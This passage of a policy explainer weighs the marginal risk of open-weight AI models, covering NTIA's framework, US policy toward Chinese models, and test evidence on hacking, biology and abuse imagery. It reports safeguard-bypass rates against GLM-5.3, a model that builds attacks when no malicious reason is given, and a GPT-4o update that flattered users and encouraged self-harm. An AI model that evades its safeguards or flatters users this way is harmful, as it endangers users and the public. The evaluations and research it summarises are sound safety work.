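| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
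| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

For example, if someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon with materials from an unregulated specialist supplier, officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the materials were already heavily regulated, officials would not act until people with less training could make the weapon. NTIA stressed that the grid illustrates a way of making decisions and doesn't propose actual thresholds.

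The grid measures what people can do with the help of any AI model, not how much open weights add to what closed models offer, so it departs from the report's own definition of marginal risk. One advantage is that a threshold for total danger would catch a long series of small increases. But officials who reached a box marked "models" would still have to work out whether open weights were responsible and whether restricting them would help.

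### What became of the policy

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, less than six months after NTIA published its report. The new administration favoured openness more strongly than NTIA had. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release open models, partly because such models could become global standards and so give the United States an advantage over its rivals.

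In private, officials were less sure about Chinese models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered in 2025 whether to put several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List, which would in effect have blocked Americans without a licence from accessing them. Two other government bodies considered issuing a warning about threats from Chinese labs.

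The discussion revived in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Semafor reported in *White House not ruling out action on open source AI models* that a senior White House official had not ruled out executive action on open models from China. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the administration preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban.

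By late July the administration was publicly defending open weights while accusing Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that distinguishing between distillation and open release could let Washington act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open models. The distinction also moved the argument away from marginal risk. If Moonshot copied Anthropic's work, it did so regardless of whether it then released the model openly. Open release may spread the benefits of the copying, but it doesn't by itself make the model more useful to a criminal than other open models.

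No restriction of the kind discussed had followed by mid-October. The newsletter article *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not put Chinese open-weight companies on the Entity List over distillation. The White House's framework for reviewing advanced models states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials were still separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models.

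There is little public evidence that the government built the monitoring system NTIA had described, with its list of risks, thresholds and planned responses. The 2026 framework comes closest to part of it by letting companies submit closed models for review before release, which could give officials early warning of what open models may later be able to do. But these reviews are voluntary, and NTIA had wanted the power to require audits where necessary. Axios also reports that the White House does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check whether a worrying result from a closed model would lead to any decision about open ones.

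## How have supporters and critics responded, and what does newer evidence show?

Most published responses address the 2023 brief, the framework paper or the general idea of marginal risk, and few address the *Science* article itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites the article, among other works on the benefits of letting people adapt models without central control, but it is hardly an outside response because Bommasani, Klyman and Longpre helped write both.

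### The case for openness

Open Future, a European think tank, welcomed the brief on 18 December 2023, days after negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act. It took the brief as further support for the Act's targeted exemptions for open developers. It also pointed out that the Act avoided licensing developers and making them liable for downstream harm, two policies the brief had warned against. Open Future repeated the brief's point that there was little evidence of marginal risk, but offered no new evidence.

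As US officials weighed action against Chinese open models in July 2026, technology companies published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter doesn't mention the authors' work or use the term "marginal risk". The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and can hardly trace modified versions. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models to find and repair weaknesses.

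The signatories also reject the assumption that closed models are safe by default. Intruders can break into a closed developer's systems, customers can misuse its models, and the models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If everyone relies on a few closed models, a single failure can affect many people. The signatories therefore want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". "Considerations for governing open foundation models" takes a similar position.

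Evidence from a closed developer supports part of this argument by showing that people do misuse closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attempts to use its Claude models for cyber operations, scams, biological misuse and other harm between December 2025 and August 2026. Unlike the developer of a downloaded model, Anthropic was able to notice these users and disrupt what they were doing, though nobody knows how many others it missed.

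Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, gives reasons to expect defenders to gain more from AI than attackers. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software with AI before releasing it. Skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation by older methods, so defenders may have more to gain. However, this argument is stronger for closed models than for open ones. Saxe expects attackers to avoid closed models, where developers can watch and block them, and thinks attackers can make open models even more useful for their purposes. He still wants American labs to release more open models because he thinks abandoning that market would be risky.

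Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that if American companies stopped publishing weights, Chinese models with weaker safeguards would spread instead. If so, the natural baseline for a new American open model is a Chinese one, and the added risk may be tiny. But safer American models would not stop a criminal from downloading a Chinese one.

Many of the letter's 25 original signatories would profit from openness. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft rents out computing power, and Meta and Mistral have published open models.

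### When the baseline moves

Critics object that many small risks can add up to a large one. In the earlier example, ten successive models each raised attackers' success rate by a tenth of a percentage point, for a total increase of one percentage point.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 conference paper, names the two baselines for measuring marginal risk. A "pre-AI" baseline excludes modern AI systems, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The researchers reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found the policies inconsistent about which baseline they used. They warn that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each model look safe while the total danger becomes unacceptable. They want developers to state which baseline they use and to prepare to reduce the total danger before it reaches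 that level.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes how companies might encourage such a shift. Some safety policies let a company weaken its precautions if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI thinks this could increase the total risk, partly because a company can easily misjudge a rival's model. Accidents, such as harmful medical advice, also tend to increase with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to the harm done by the first. And a single company that lowers its standards could give many others an excuse to do the same. GovAI considers marginal risk a generally sensible approach and objects mainly to using competitors as the baseline.

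Both studies are about company policies, and their objection applies only partly to the framework paper. One of the paper's two main baselines, web search, changes fairly slowly, at least without AI, but the other, closed models, changes quickly, as do the older open models that NTIA added.

A moving baseline is still right for judging a ban on a particular model, because attackers can fall back on older models. But a government also needs a fixed baseline to see whether the total danger is growing.

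### Waiting for proof

NTIA acknowledged that proof of harm may come too late to act on. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues had raised the underlying problem before the brief appeared, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open release had done more good than harm for most AI so far, but expected that some models in the near future would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, because the release can't be undone. A developer who fixes a flaw can't make anyone install the fixed version, and criminals have good reason to keep using the old one.

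*Open Technical Problems*, which Seger also helped write, gives a more recent comparison. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored an earlier one. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model downloaded more than 3 million times a month. Three of the *Science* authors therefore agree with Seger that release is irreversible. There is still disagreement about how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

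Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one, so a mistaken delay is easier to correct than a mistaken release. But delay also keeps researchers and small companies from using the model in the meantime. To address this tradeoff, the authors suggested in their comment to NTIA that evidence be produced faster by funding research and perhaps requiring disclosure.

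Some open developers favour staged release. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes testing the model, checking whether defenders are ready for it, and choosing the most open form of release that the evidence supports. The final stage is as irreversible as an immediate release, but the developer has more time to find problems before reaching it.

### Testing before release

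Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded to the industry letter within four days. He opposed banning American companies from using open models, arguing that anyone misusing them is unlikely to be a legitimate US business. Instead, he wanted mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyber and biological risks, as well as alignment risks, which arise when a model acts against its developers' intentions. He welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

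Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights can increase competition and give customers more control, but he doubted that open weights necessarily help defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending a population takes years. The disagreement concerns the fifth step of the framework, how easily people can defend against a new risk. Defense may well be easier for software, which a company can repair in days, than against viruses.

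Amodei's position is closer to the paper's than the public dispute suggests. He too wants evidence to decide whether open models add risk, writing that the answer "should emerge from testing". But "Considerations for governing open foundation models" calls for evidence before any substantial requirements, whereas Amodei would require the tests to get that evidence.

Supporters could reply that such a rule would again burden developers of open models more than developers of closed ones. A closed model might pass with its filters switched on, but testers would have to assume that users of an open model will remove its filters. Tse and colleagues accept this difference, and their framework recommends more cautious capability limits for open models than for closed ones. Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open models, helped write the framework.

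Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells access to closed models and would benefit from a test that its open competitors failed more often. Amodei denied that protecting American AI companies from competition had ever been his goal.

### Evidence on cyberattacks

In February 2024 the framework paper rated the marginal risk from using open models to find software flaws as low. Open models have since become much better at hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute compares them with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

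The institute also tested models on a simulated company network. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results don't show how the model would do against a well-guarded company.

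Attackers can also make more attempts when each one costs less. AISI estimated that a long run on the network cost $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used newer closed models as its baseline in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2, an open model, trailed all of them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, and on CTF-Archive, a set of hacking puzzles.

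| Model | Access | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI switched off some of the closed models' safeguards for these tests, so the scores reflect the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them. In a separate test, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without giving a malicious reason. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later scored higher than GLM-5.2 in a joint test by the two institutes, but still well below the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

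Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find software flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of two leading closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside testers were less impressed. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared it with earlier closed models for the research group Epoch AI and found a gap of six to seven months. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

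An open model that lags behind closed models may still pose a large marginal risk if the closed models refuse to help criminals. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested this for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In simulations, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though it could also help defenders.

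This study uses protected closed models as its baseline, a comparison missing from most of the earlier research. However, Anthropic was comparing a competitor's model with its own. The exact percentages also matter less than they seem to, because people who run the weights themselves can remove the safeguards altogether. Z.ai's defence, Baptista and Chen reported in August, was that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools instead of depending on a few closed developers.

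All of these results come from tests, and evidence of actual harm is harder to interpret. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that little seemed to have changed in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, despite predictions of disaster. A wave of reports of critical software flaws, known as "Black October", then followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it and that "fine" might not be the right word for what was coming.

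Lambert compared what happened with what people had predicted, not with what would have happened without GLM-5.3. Closed models can also find flaws, so it isn't clear from the wave of reports how much open release contributed. A flaw can also be reported without anyone having used it in an attack. Lambert cites an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from visitors using Firefox. A criminal would still have had to get people to visit the site.

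### Evidence on biology

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled, well-funded attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained unreleased versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared these versions with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and with other companies' open models.

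The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1, an open model. The hacking version did worse than o3 overall. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability already available from open models. They had not given the other open models the same training, so the true difference could be smaller.

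How risky open release looks depends partly on whether the closed model used for comparison has its safeguards on. OpenAI used a version of o3 that did not refuse dangerous requests, to represent the most an attacker might get out of a closed model. Anthropic left Claude's safeguards on when it tested GLM-5.3, which makes open release look riskier than OpenAI's approach does. Each choice suited the company that made it, since OpenAI was about to publish weights and Anthropic sells only closed models.

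In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI's approach as "a moving target" without outside oversight. That description fits the comparison with other open models, which gets easier to pass each time somebody publishes a more dangerous one. But OpenAI also checked the special versions against a fixed danger level, "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. According to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they did not reach it. OpenAI set that level itself, so the objection about oversight still stands.

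Newer open models seem to have weaker biology safeguards than closed ones. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions far more often than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could help anyone make a weapon.

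Attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data have had mixed results. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as its general ability would predict. *Open Technical Problems* cites other experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, and suggests the details of the filtering may explain why the results differ. It leaves open whether filtering can also limit offensive hacking, which is closely related to defensive work.

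### Evidence on sexual imagery

The newer evidence on sexual imagery is consistent with the authors' early findings. *Open Technical Problems* reports that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, citing sources including the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images. The baseline here is the other tools that offenders use. The finding shows which models they prefer, but not how many fewer images they would make if they had only closed models.
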